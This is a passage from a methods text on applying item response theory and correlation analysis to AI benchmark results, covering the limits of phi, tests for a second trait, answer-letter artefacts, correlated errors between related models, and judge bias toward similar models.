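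The strongest argument for averages is that evaluators can choose the weights. A 2PL model weights items by how sharply they separate the models in the study, which may have little to do with how much the items matter. If every model refuses to help with a biological weapon, that item can't separate them, but an evaluator may still want a future failure on it to outweigh a hundred trivial successes. With a weighted average, the evaluator can set that weight openly, and people who disagree can change it and recalculate.

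This argument works only if someone has chosen the weights. In the 2022 survey, eight of the 46 questions concern policing and four concern immigration, so a plain average gives policing twice the weight of immigration, probably without anyone having decided that it should. Averaging the issue scores instead gives the two issues equal weight. Evaluators also should not average results when the opposition between them is the main finding, as when models that do better on a refusal benchmark do worse on an over-refusal benchmark.

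### What to report beside an average

On a graded scale, the standard deviation distinguishes A and B from C. On yes-or-no items, the average already determines the standard deviation, so evaluators should report a score for each issue and the number of items it is based on. They should choose the issues before seeing the results, because it's easy to find some grouping afterward that makes a model look contradictory. They should also report how often the answers changed between runs and prompts, to distinguish a stable neutral answer from an even split between two extremes.

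Person fit can reveal a mixed profile even when all the items are yes-or-no, provided they differ in difficulty. Suppose taxes and policing each have three items, with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 and a discrimination of 2, and a conservative answer scores 1. A consistent moderate would give conservative answers to the two items at −1 and liberal answers to the two at 1, and might give one of each to the two at 0. Its estimated position would then be 0 and its l_z 0.74. A model with conservative answers on every tax item and liberal answers on every policing item also has a position of 0, but its l_z is −2.35. If all six items had a difficulty of 0, every pattern with three conservative answers would be equally likely at that position, so both models would have the same l_z. Even with well-spread difficulties, A and B would get the same l_z, so the issue scores are needed to show which of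 them is conservative on taxes.

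## Correlations between items: how many traits there are

To report a score for each issue, an evaluator has to decide which items belong together. The evaluator should start by reading the items, then use item correlations to check whether the models' answers fit the grouping.

For two items marked right or wrong, we can sort the models into those that passed both items, only the first, only the second, or neither. Call the numbers in these groups n₁₁, n₁₀, n₀₁ and n₀₀. The *phi coefficient* is

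φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √((n₁₁ + n₁₀)(n₀₁ + n₀₀)(n₁₁ + n₀₁)(n₁₀ + n₀₀)).

φ is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to 0s and 1s. If 8 models passed both items, 8 passed neither, 2 passed only the first and 2 passed only the second, φ is 60/100, or 0.6. Calculating φ for every pair gives the item correlation matrix, which has a row and a column for each item and 1s on the diagonal. For MMLU-Pro, the matrix would cover about 75 million pairs of questions, all estimated from the same 48 models.

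### What blocks of correlations mean

If we list related items next to each other in the correlation matrix, groups that rise and fall together appear as blocks of positive values. Suppose the tax items in a questionnaire correlate positively with one another, and so do the policing items. If the correlations between tax and policing items are also positive, one trait could be enough. One trait could also be enough if they are negative, because reversing the coding of the policing items would make every correlation positive. If they are near zero, we need two traits.

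Some correlation patterns are inconsistent with a single-trait 2PL however we code the items. Under this model, two items correlate positively if their discriminations have the same sign and negatively if the signs differ. So among any three items, either all three correlations are positive or exactly two are negative. If policing items correlate positively with both tax and immigration items, but tax and immigration items correlate negatively with each other, the 2PL does not fit. The cause could be a second trait, or a statement that models at both extremes of the trait reject. With few models, the pattern could also be due to chance.

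If a test has right answers and measures one trait, no two items should correlate negatively. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) prove this for the Rasch model in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*. Under local independence, two items can vary together only because models differ in their positions on the trait, and a higher position raises the chance of success on both. A question that correlates negatively with the rest is therefore suspect. Truong and colleagues used this and two related signals to flag questions in nine benchmarks, and experts confirmed flaws in up to 84% of those flagged.

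Positive correlations between all items don't establish that the items measure a single trait. If models that are better at mathematics also tend to be better at reading, mathematics and reading items will correlate positively even though they test two abilities.

Deleting items that correlate negatively with others doesn't show that there is only one trait either. Truong and Koyejo removed questions in 19 rounds, each time dropping the 500 with the largest share of negative correlations. This left 11,243 of 20,743 questions, and the share of negative correlations fell from 23% to 1.67%. Some of that fall was guaranteed, because they chose which questions to drop by their negative correlations. If the deleted questions tested a second ability, the filtered benchmark no longer contains the evidence for it.

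### The ceiling on phi

The size of a phi coefficient is harder to interpret than its sign. Suppose 90 of 100 models pass an easy item, 10 pass a hard one, and every model that passes the hard item also passes the easy one.

| | Passes the hard item | Fails the hard item |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the easy item | 10 | 80 |
| Fails the easy item | 0 | 10 |

The two items could hardly fit together better, yet φ = (10 × 10 − 80 × 0)/900 = 0.11. No other table with these pass rates gives a higher value. If a share p of the models passes the easier item and a share q passes the harder one, the largest possible phi is

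φ_max = √(q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q))).

This equals 1 only when p = q. The minimum of phi can also be above −1. If 90 of 100 models pass each of two items, at least 80 must pass both, so phi can't fall below −0.11. Conflicts between very easy items therefore barely show up in a phi matrix.

Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth (2024), in *Measuring Dependence between Events*, explain that phi measures how close two events are to being the same event, not how strongly one depends on the other. They use the example of a smallpox epidemic in Leicester in 1892–93, in which 2 of 199 vaccinated patients and 19 of 158 unvaccinated patients died. The phi between vaccination and recovery is only 0.23. They recommend alternatives such as Cole's coefficient, which divides the covariance by the largest value possible given how often each event occurs. It is 0.83 for the epidemic and 1 for the easy and hard items.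 *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) describes a coefficient for pairs of benchmark items that scales the covariance in the same way.

Rescaling can mislead when there is little evidence. If one of the ten models that passed the hard item had failed the easy one, with both pass rates unchanged, the groups would be 9, 81, 1 and 9. Phi would fall from 0.11 to 0, and Cole's coefficient from 1 to 0. Phi understates the relation, but readers can't tell from Cole's coefficient alone that it depends on one model in a hundred.

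### The tetrachoric correlation

The most common way around the ceiling is the *tetrachoric correlation*, which estimates the correlation between two hidden continuous quantities behind the right and wrong answers. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* sets out the steps:

1. Assume that each item has a hidden quantity with a standard normal distribution, and that a model passes the item when its value is above a threshold.
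2. Set each threshold from the pass rate. It is −1.28 for an item that 90% of models pass and 1.28 for one that 10% pass.
3. Find the correlation between the two hidden quantities that best reproduces the four counts.
4. Repeat this for every pair of items, then adjust the matrix if the separate estimates contradict one another. For example, A can't correlate at 0.9 with B, and B at 0.9 with C, if A and C are unrelated.

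For the easy and hard items, the empty cell pushes the estimate to 1, and the version with one exception gives 0. So the tetrachoric correlation is as fragile as Cole's coefficient, and it also assumes normality. Truong and Koyejo found that tetrachoric correlations ranged from −1 to +1 among pairs of questions whose wording a language model represented almost identically. This may show that similar questions test different things, but nearly empty cells may also explain some of the spread.

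### Eigenvalues, loadings and the difficulty factor

A matrix of 75 million correlations is too large to read, so researchers summarise it with eigenvalues. They rescale every item to have a variance of 1, then compute a weighted total of the items, with the squared weights adding up to 1. The first eigenvalue is the highest variance such a total can have, and the weights that achieve it are the items' *loadings*. The second eigenvalue is the highest variance of such a total that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The eigenvalues always add up to the number of items. If the items are all uncorrelated, every eigenvalue is 1. If n items all correlate at r, the first eigenvalue is 1 + (n − 1)r, so many weak correlations can produce a large first eigenvalue.

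An eigenvalue well above the rest suggests a factor, and the loadings show which items belong to it. But the ceiling on phi can produce a factor that reflects only differences in item difficulty. Suppose that 90%, 80%, 20% and 10% of models pass four items, and that any model that passes one item also passes all the easier ones. A single trait then explains every answer.

| Pass rate | φ with 90% item | φ with 80% item | φ with 20% item | φ with 10% item | First loading | Second loading |
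|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| 80% | 0.67 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| 20% | 0.17 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.52 | −0.46 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.48 | −0.53 |

The matrix has an easy block and a hard block, and its eigenvalues are 2.02, 1.32, 0.34 and 0.31. A common rule of thumb counts eigenvalues above 1, so it would find two traits here. The second is a *difficulty factor*, which separates easy items from hard ones. Plotting the loadings on the second factor against the pass rates usually reveals it. The tetrachoric correlations between these items are all 1, so their only nonzero eigenvalue is 4.

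When answers are noisier, a single trait doesn't look dominant even with tetrachoric correlations. In a simulation by Takayama and Shimizu, 100 respondents who differed in only one ability answered 100 items, and the first eigenvalue accounted for just 49% of the total. The rest came mainly from chance in each answer, since the share rose to 100% when they used the exact probabilities of success instead of right-or-wrong answers. So a first factor that explains only half the variation isn't evidence against a single trait.

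### Testing for a second trait

Noise alone spreads the eigenvalues, because correlations estimated from a limited number of models are never exactly zero. If the items are all unrelated and the table is large, the eigenvalues should stay below the Marchenko–Pastur edge,

λ₊ = (1 + √γ)²,

where γ is the number of items divided by the number of rows. With 173 items and 100 rows, γ is 1.73 and the edge is 5.36. For MMLU-Pro's 12,257 items and 48 models, the edge is about 288, so an eigenvalue of 200 would mean nothing.

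Parallel analysis finds a similar limit by shuffling each column separately, which keeps the pass rates but breaks any links between items, and then recalculating the eigenvalues. After many shuffles, an eigenvalue from the original data counts as evidence of structure only if it is larger than, say, 95% of the shuffled ones of the same rank.

Both tests compare the data with unrelated items, which is the wrong comparison when the rows are different AI models. Strong models pass more items than weak ones, so skill alone makes all the items correlate, and a difficulty factor can then exceed the limit too. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) simulated 24 models with one skill on 391 questions. The median second eigenvalue was 28.2, above the Marchenko–Pastur edge of 25.4, so the edge would usually have indicated a second skill that didn't exist.

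A better comparison is with a fitted one-trait model. We fit a 2PL, generate many artificial tables from it, and compare the real second eigenvalue with theirs. The artificial tables also contain the difficulty factor, so that factor no longer counts as evidence of a second trait. If the AI models guess on multiple-choice questions, the fitted model has to allow for that too. Ali checks this by requiring the simulations to reproduce the first eigenvalue, which mostly reflects skill.

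Residual correlations can help locate any structure beyond the trait. A residual is the observed answer minus the fitted probability, x − P. If a model with an 80% chance on each of two questions fails both because it misread their shared passage, both residuals are −0.8. Correlating the residuals of two items across models gives the psychometrician Wendy Yen's Q3 statistic, a direct check on local independence. Q3 is very noisy when there are few models. With 24 models, a single correlation has a standard error of about 0.2, and 391 questions form 76,245 pairs, so thousands of pairs would exceed 0.4 in size by chance. An eigenvalue test combines the pairs and can detect a pattern too weak to show in any single pair.

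Takayama and Shimizu also fitted one factor to each MMLU subject and measured the correlations that remained. In high school psychology, the first eigenvalue was 12.7 times the second, and the typical leftover correlation was 0.07. In abstract algebra, the ratio was only 1.7 and the typical leftover correlation was 0.19. With about 6,500 models, noise is unlikely to explain such a large second factor in algebra, even if many of the models are near-copies. The factor could be a second mathematical skill, but Ali's experiments suggest another possible explanation.

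### A second factor that followed the answer letter

If some language models lack a piece of knowledge, each model should get the questions that need it right or wrong together. Ali tested whether such patterns come from shared gaps in knowledge.

The first set of experiments tested one model at a time. Each model answered the same questions in 30 to 100 rounds, with randomness switched on. Its knowledge was the same in every round, so knowledge couldn't cause it to get two questions right in the same rounds and wrong in the others. Unrelated items are therefore the right comparison here. Ali kept the borderline questions, which the model got right in 5% to 95% of rounds.

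In twelve experiments, every answer had its own random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. None of the twelve produced an eigenvalue above the edge. In three more experiments, all the questions in a round shared either a seed or a prompt containing five worked examples. The table shows those three and two of the twelve for comparison.

| Model and set-up (MMLU, 100 rounds) | Borderline questions | Edge | Largest eigenvalue | Eigenvalues above the edge |
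|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, separate seeds | 43 | 2.74 | 2.56 | 0 |
| Llama-3-8B, separate seeds | 173 | 5.36 | 4.97 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, shared seed | 41 | 2.69 | 10.00 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, shared prompt | 93 | 3.86 | 4.77 | 2 |
| Llama-3-8B, shared prompt | 264 | 6.89 | 11.31 | 2 |

With a shared seed, the same random numbers pushed a whole round of answers towards the same letter. A round that favoured B did better on questions whose correct answer was B and worse on the others. These gains and losses cancelled out, so each round's total score looked normal. Llama-3-8B produced a similar pattern with shared prompts because it copied the answer letters in the worked examples. Qwen2.5-7B didn't copy the letters, but its answers agreed more between rounds that shared an example.

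The null results from separate seeds are strong evidence against patterns that affect many questions, but much weaker evidence against small clusters of linked questions. In simulations with Llama-3-8B's 173 borderline questions, the test always detected a correlation of 0.05 between the hidden quantities behind the answers when all the questions were linked. When only nine were linked, the test missed a correlation of 0.2 at least three-quarters of the time.

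Twenty-four models from ten families answered 500 MMLU questions. Each question appeared four times, with the options reordered so that the correct answer appeared once at each letter. In the original order, 460 questions separated the models. The first factor was overall skill, and models' scores on it correlated at 0.94 with their accuracy. The second eigenvalue was 49.9, higher than in 99% of simulations under each of three one-skill statistical models that allowed for guessing.

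Rotating the answer options showed that this second factor reflected the letter of the correct answer. Without that test, it could have been mistaken for an area of knowledge that some models lacked. If a question's correct answer moved from B to C, a factor based on letters should have given it a loading like those of the questions whose answer had originally been C, while a factor based on content should have left its loading unchanged. Across the three rotations, the new loadings correlated at 0.60 to 0.64 with the loadings predicted from the letter, but at only −0.06 to 0.16 with the questions' own old loadings.

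The second factor depended largely on one model. Llama-3.2-1B chose A in 81% of its replies and scored below the 25% expected from random guessing when the correct answer was any other letter. Without it, the second eigenvalue fell to 35.0, below the new 99th percentile of 40.1. Removing any other single model left the second eigenvalue between 47.1 and 52.4. A smaller letter pattern remained among the other 23 models, and a test that combined the second, third and fourth eigenvalues still rejected the hypothesis of a single skill with guessing.

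### What remained after rotation

Ali then counted a question as correct only if a model got it right in all four orders. This removes most of the benefit of favouring one letter, because a model guessing with any fixed letter preference has at most a 1 in 256 chance of being right all four times. On the 391 questions that still separated the models, the second eigenvalue was 29.0, close to the 28.2 from a simulation with a single skill. The second factor's loadings followed the questions' pass rates, as expected for a difficulty factor.

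The third and fourth eigenvalues were slightly too large for a single skill. The combined test gave p = 0.026 against the 2PL and 0.041 against the Rasch model, but it rejects the single-skill hypothesis a little too often when that hypothesis is true. After correction, the p-values ranged from 0.017 to 0.057.

Closely related models seem to account for most of this excess. Ali had listed four groups of sibling models before running the test. Keeping only one model from each group ended the rejection in all 24 possible combinations, while removing five other models at random never did. Later checks pointed to two pairs, Phi-3-mini with Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B, whose residuals correlated more strongly than those of any other pair. Removing Llama-3.2-1B alone also ended the rejection, so its part in the remaining excess is unclear.

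The 24 models could still differ in more than one skill, because the test can miss a weaker second skill. Ali simulated data in which a second skill affected 125 science and mathematics questions. The test detected that skill more than 90% of the time when it was as strong as the first, but only about a fifth of the time when it was half as strong.

Ali states several other limits. Dropping the 217 questions to which at least one model gave an unreadable reply removes the remaining excess. Ali chose several analyses after seeing the data, including the removals that identified the two pairs, and didn't correct the thresholds for the number of comparison models and scoring rules tried. Ali also didn't test why the models in each pair fail together. The comparison across models covers only 500 questions from one benchmark, and the 24 models' size, design, family and training data vary together.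 The test can also miss patterns found in only a few models or only in the probabilities behind the answers.

All the models were small by current standards, and their accuracy in the original order ranged from 35% to 73%. Letter preferences matter most when models guess, so stronger models would probably show less of this effect on the same questions, though they may show it on questions that are hard for them. Letter preferences could also explain some of the second factor in abstract algebra, where many of the leaderboard's models were probably close to guessing, and rotating the options would test whether they do.

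### A common cause or a network

A block of correlated items that survives these checks could come from a latent trait or from direct links between the items, as in a network model. One network model for right-or-wrong answers, the Ising model from physics, gives a pattern of answers a probability proportional to

exp(Σ τⱼxⱼ + Σ ωⱼₖxⱼxₖ).

Here x is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, τⱼ makes item j easier or harder, and the second sum runs over all pairs of items. A positive link ωⱼₖ makes correct answers to items j and k more likely to occur together.

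A simple case shows why data often can't distinguish the two accounts. Suppose every link has the same positive value ω, and let S be the number of correct answers. The second sum is then ω(S² − S)/2. The factor e^(ωS²/2) equals the average of e^(√ω·S·z) when z follows a standard normal distribution. Substituting this average splits the formula into a separate factor for each item, given z. The result is a one-trait model that predicts exactly the same response table as the network. In this model, z is the position and every item has a discrimination of √ω, although the positions no longer follow a normal distribution.

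Sparser networks are easier to distinguish from a common cause. Suppose skill A supports B and B supports C, and each link produces a correlation of 0.6. A and C then correlate at 0.36, but they don't correlate among models with the same level of B. If a common cause makes all three skills correlate at 0.6, A and C still correlate at 0.375 once we hold B fixed. This calculation assumes that we measure B without error. If we measured B with a single noisy item, holding that measurement fixed would leave some correlation between A and C even in a true chain.

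According to Truong and Koyejo, another difference is that removing an item doesn't affect the other correlations in a latent-trait model but may reduce them in a network. Deleting an item's column from a finished table can't test this, because the correlations between the other columns stay the same. The test would require removing the skill it measures from the AI models and evaluating them again. When a language model sees each question in a separate prompt, one answer can't influence the next, so the network's links have to be between skills rather than answers.

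A common cause can also be something other than an ability, such as the preference for the letter A in Ali's data. Training data could be another common cause. If a developer trains its models on both law and chemistry exams, the models may do well on both even though neither subject helps with the other. The three factors that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found in safety benchmarks could also reflect training, since developers may train several kinds of refusal together.

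Experiments can separate these explanations better than another fit to the same table, as rotating the options did for answer letters. For law and chemistry, a researcher could train copies of one model on chemistry alone and then test both subjects. If the scores were correlated only because developers usually teach both subjects, the law score should not change. If it rises, a shared ability or a direct link between the two skills becomes more plausible. The researcher could distinguish between those two by testing several other subjects. A shared ability should improve all of them roughly in line with their loadings, while direct links should mainly help the subjects closest to chemistry.

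## Correlations between models: which models answer alike

The near-duplicate pairs in Ali's data appear when we compare rows of the response table instead of columns. A model correlation shows whether two models tend to succeed and fail on the same items. Evaluators can use it to find near-copies, choose a judge, or check whether a second model gives an independent opinion. Counting how often two models match is a poor substitute.

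### Correcting for accuracy and difficulty

Suppose two models each answer 90% of items correctly and their mistakes are unrelated. Both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of items and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so by chance they agree in correctness on 82% of items. Two models with 50% accuracy and unrelated mistakes agree on only 50%. If all the models on a leaderboard improve, their agreement will rise even if their mistakes remain unrelated.

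Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on a correction called error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

If the two 90% models match on 90% of items, κ is 0.08/0.18 = 0.44. When two models have the same accuracy, κ equals the phi coefficient between their rows, so it has the same limits and can't fall far below zero when both are very accurate.

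This correction accounts for accuracy but not for differences in item difficulty. Suppose a test has 80 items that every model solves and 20 that each model has a 50% chance of solving, independently of the others. Two models will average 90% accuracy and match on about 90 items, which again gives a κ of 0.44. They agree more than the correction predicts only because the same items are hard for both.

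Subtracting each item's mean score solves the problem in this example. Every score on the easy items becomes 0, every score on the hard ones becomes +0.5 or −0.5, and the correlation between the two rows is about zero. If the models differ in skill, subtracting the probability predicted by a fitted 2PL works better, because a strong model scores above the mean on most items. The correlation between two models' remaining scores is their residual correlation.

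Subtracting item means also lowers the average correlation between models to about −1/(M − 1) for M models, because the remaining scores on each item add up to zero across models. With six models the average is about −0.2, so a correlation of zero is above average. The subtraction also removes any error that every model shares.

### Agreement on the same wrong option

Two models can miss the same question by choosing different wrong answers. Suppose they both miss the same 10 questions out of 100, each with four options. Error consistency is 1 whichever wrong options they choose. Goel and colleagues' measure, CAPA, counts different wrong answers as disagreement. In this example, it is 1 if the models always choose the same wrong option and 0.46 if they never do. CAPA can also use the probabilities that models assign to the options, so it treats a 51–49 split and a 49–51 split as nearly the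 same answer.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two public leaderboards to calculate how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a question wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement when both are wrong | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

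Every pair on Hugging Face agreed more often than random choice would predict, and so did 97.5% of the pairs on HELM.

A regression on the Hugging Face data estimated that sharing a developer raises this agreement by 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture by 7.6. On HELM, where architectures are often secret, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points. Accuracy mattered more on HELM, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 14 points more often than two average models, compared with about 5 points more often on Hugging Face.

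Kim and colleagues suggest that models' errors become more alike as the models improve. That may be true, but measured agreement can also rise because more accurate models are marked wrong on a different set of questions. Suppose 5 of 100 four-option questions have a faulty answer key, and two models both give the true answer to them. On the other 95, the models err independently and choose wrong options at random. If each errs on 45 of the 95, they give the same answer to about 46% of the questions on which both are marked wrong. If each errs on only 5, the figure is about 97%, although their real mistakes are no more alike. Questions with one very tempting wrong option could have a similar effect. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores differences in difficulty and in how close a wrong answer is to the right one.

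Their third dataset has a different problem. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers subtracted a human rating from each model's rating before correlating the results. Any mistake in the human rating therefore becomes part of both models' "errors". If the human's mistakes vary as much as each model's, two models' "errors" will correlate at 0.5 even if their own mistakes are independent. The regression estimated an average correlation of about 0.65, so much of that correlation could come from the human ratings.

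### Sampling each answer five times

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) adjust for how attractive each wrong option is. They ran 38 models on ten benchmarks and sampled five answers per question from each model. For each pair of models, they compared every answer from one with every answer from the other on the same question. Their measure is the share of comparisons in which both answers are the same wrong answer, among those in which at least one answer is wrong.

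Suppose two models each answer a question five times, and the correct answer is A. One model answers B three times and A twice, and the other answers B three times, C once and A once. Of the 25 possible pairs of answers, 3 × 3 = 9 match on B and 2 × 1 = 2 are both correct. The measure leaves out the pairs that are both correct, so it is 9/23, or 39%. Comparing only each model's most common answer would give 100%.

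The agreement expected by chance is

h × p₁p₂ / (p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates and h is the chance that two wrong answers from the other 36 models match, averaged over questions. If both error rates are 40%, the fraction is 0.25. With wrong answers spread evenly over three options, h is 1/3 and the expected agreement is 8%. If most models fall for the same option and h is 0.7, it is 17.5%. An observed agreement of 20% gives a corrected κ of 0.13 in the first case and 0.03 in the second.

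However, the formula uses each model's overall error rate, so it doesn't adjust for questions that are hard for everyone. In the earlier example with 80 easy items and 20 hard ones, two unrelated models whose wrong answers were spread over three options would get a κ of about 0.09. A positive κ can therefore come from question difficulty alone. Comparisons between pairs of similar accuracy are more informative.

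Tieman and Markou tested whether models' ordinary writing can predict which pairs share errors. Each model wrote 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They then measured how much space was saved by compressing two models' responses together, after adjusting for which characters the texts contained. Pairs whose texts had less in common tended to share fewer wrong answers. With accuracy and similarity of meaning held fixed, the rank correlation between difference in writing and shared wrong answers averaged −0.216 across ten benchmarks, with a 95% interval from −0.309 to −0.122. The correlation was negative on all ten, but it accounts for only about 5% of the remaining variation in ranks, so comparing writing can't replace testing the models on the task itself.

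The 38 models form 703 pairs, but these are not independent, because one unusual model affects all 37 pairs that include it. Tieman and Markou therefore resampled models instead of pairs to calculate each benchmark's interval. They estimate that differences between individual models account for 61–85% of the variation in shared errors. If the share were 60%, an average over 703 pairs would be only about as precise as one over 31 independent pairs. Kim and colleagues' Hugging Face regression uses 60,726 pairs as observations, which on the same assumption would be equivalent to about 290 independent pairs. Its standard errors are therefore probably too small, especially for accuracy, because each model's accuracy enters 348 pairs.

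### Comparing stances

Stance items have no shared errors to count, but we can still compare models' positions. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) did this in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, before Sweden's parliamentary election. They asked six models for 77 kinds of text, such as speeches and policy briefs, on each of 107 policy propositions. Another language model classified each text from "only con" (−2) to "only pro" (+2), and a model's position on a proposition was the average score of its texts. The table covers prompts that didn't tell the model which side to take. Each model's correlation and difference are averages over its comparisons with the other five.

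| Model | Correlation | Absolute difference | Propositions with mostly neutral texts | Propositions with mostly one-sided support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.822 | 0.238 | 31 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.807 | 0.257 | 11 | 38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.823 | 0.236 | 43 | 27 |
| Mistral Large | 0.786 | 0.256 | 22 | 31 |
| GPT Chat Latest | 0.773 | 0.426 | 77 | 2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.627 | 0.354 | 9 | 50 |

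GPT ranks the propositions much as the other models do, but it differs most from them in the size of its positions, since it usually writes balanced text and scores nearer to zero. Grok often takes a side, and its ranking differs most from the others' because it supports different propositions most strongly. For example, Grok scored +1.22 on requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, where the other five averaged −0.03, and −0.46 on introducing a third legal gender, where the others averaged +0.83.

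The correlation between two models' positions and the difference between them can each mislead on their own. If one model's position on every issue is exactly half of another's, the two correlate perfectly even though one takes much stronger positions. Two models that stay within 0.1 of zero on every issue differ by at most 0.2 on any issue, but their correlation could be anything from −1 to +1.

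The correlation between two models also depends on how the items are coded. If two models score (2, 1, 2, 1) and (1, 2, 1, 2) on four statements, their correlation is −1. If we reword the second and fourth statements as their opposites and the models stay consistent, the scores become (2, −1, 2, −1) and (1, −2, 1, −2), and the correlation is +1. The mean absolute difference is 1 both times. Bruinsma and colleagues scored support for each proposition as written, and the propositions point in different political directions, so scoring every item from liberal to conservative would change the correlations between models but not the differences. An alternative measure, Σxy/√(Σx²Σy²), doesn't subtract each model's average and equals 0.8 under both codings.

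The prompts may also have made the models look more alike. One prompt described as neutral asks for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which invites support. No model wrote mostly opposing texts on any proposition. If the wording invites support more strongly for some propositions than for others, it will raise all the correlations. The researchers have not finished checking the automatic classification against human coders, so small differences in the table deserve little weight.

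### Related models are not independent respondents

Standard item response models assume that each AI model's answers are independent of the others' once we know the models' positions on the latent traits. An exact copy of a model breaks this assumption. It adds no information about the items, but its answers enter the likelihood a second time, which shrinks the standard errors.

For partial copies, we can estimate the loss with the design effect from survey research. If N models come in families of n, and models in the same family have a residual correlation of r, they are worth about

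N / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent models. Take 48 models in twelve families of four, with r = 0.5. They are worth about 19, and the best-case standard error of an item's difficulty rises from 0.32 to 0.51.

The correlation in this formula has to be a residual one. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) had five language models judge software packages and estimated that their combined answers were worth 1.6 independent evaluations. The calculation compares how much the number of positive votes varies between packages with the variation expected if every vote were random with the same probability of being positive. This counts agreement on correct answers as dependence. Five models that were always right would give each package either no positive votes or five, so the calculation would count them as a single evaluation.

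Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) avoid that mistake in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* by comparing errors. They gave 15 open-weight models 529 questions about quantities that people can only estimate. Errors in single answers from different models correlated at 0.591 across questions, so averaging thirty such answers is about as accurate as averaging 1.65 independent estimates. This figure measures how well an average approaches the truth, and it would understate the effective number of respondents for a 2PL. Much of the correlation could come from the questions themselves, which a 2PL partly represents through difficulty.

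A family can also create a separate dimension. Suppose 12 of 48 models are siblings that answer each of 200 questions correctly with 80% probability, perhaps because they trained on similar text, while the other 36 models do so with 40% probability. Any two of these questions then correlate at about 0.12, even if nothing else connects them. This produces an eigenvalue of about 25, well above the Marchenko–Pastur edge of 9.2 for a table of this size. With only one sibling left in the table, the correlation would be about 0.02. The family does differ from the other models, but how important that difference looks depends on how many versions the developer released.

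### Handling families in a fit

Evaluators can keep one model from each family and refit the latent-trait model. They should list the families before looking at the results, as Ali did, and repeat the fit with different members of each family. If a second dimension disappears whichever members they keep, it probably reflected family membership.

Developers' names aren't enough to identify families of models. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. They both missed about 22% of the questions, or some 3,100, and gave different answers to only about four of those. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. Residual correlations between models can reveal such pairs, and with thousands of items they are much more precise than residual correlations between items. For 12,257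 independent items, the standard error is about 0.01. But removing correlated models until one trait fits would be as circular as deleting items until it does, so evaluators should also report the fit to the full table.

Averaging models by family makes correlation estimates less precise because it leaves fewer data points. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) averaged 14 models into seven families before correlating a screening measure with an outcome of debates between copies of a model. The rank correlation was 0.893, and it stayed between 0.829 and 0.943 when the researchers left out any one family. When they also controlled for initial accuracy, the correlation was 0.767, but with only seven families the p-value was 0.088.

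In the example with twelve families of four, the standard error of difficulty is 0.51 with all 48 models, after accounting for their dependence, and would be 0.64 with only one model from each family. It is therefore better to keep every model when estimating the item parameters, but resample whole families to calculate the uncertainty. If a large family dominates the table, evaluators can instead estimate the item parameters from one model per family, then use those estimates to place the remaining models. This gives every model a position without giving any family extra influence on the scale.

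### What a map of similar models can be used for

A matrix of correlations between models shows which ones answer alike, which can help in choosing a judge. Goel and colleagues had nine language models mark answers from 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose answers resembled their own, and the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). Using a judge from another company may not remove this preference, since judges also favored similar models outside their own family.

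The main objection to such maps is that they show how alike models are but not what the likeness consists of. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that different models' average errors on each question correlated at 0.60–0.69, even after removing the models' shared tendency to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. They point out that similar training text, the way the questions were built and errors in the answer key could all produce this. Removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed the models' average errors by only about 5%, which makes the answer key an unlikely main cause but does not rule out the other two. Unlike in Kim and colleagues' data, models from the same family were not detectably more alike than other models, though with only 15 models the study could have missed a modest family effect.

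Two models can have a correlation of 0.4 because they learned the same false claim or because they prefer the same answer letter, and what an evaluator should do next depends on which it is. If they learned the same false claim, neither can catch the other's error. If they only share a letter preference, reordering the options may remove most of the correlation, and the models could still check each other's written work.

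An evaluator can start by sorting the items by the product of the two models' residuals. The residual correlation is built from these products, so the items with the largest products contribute most to it. The evaluator can then read those items and look for a shared topic, format or faulty answer key.

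## What fits to real evaluation data have found

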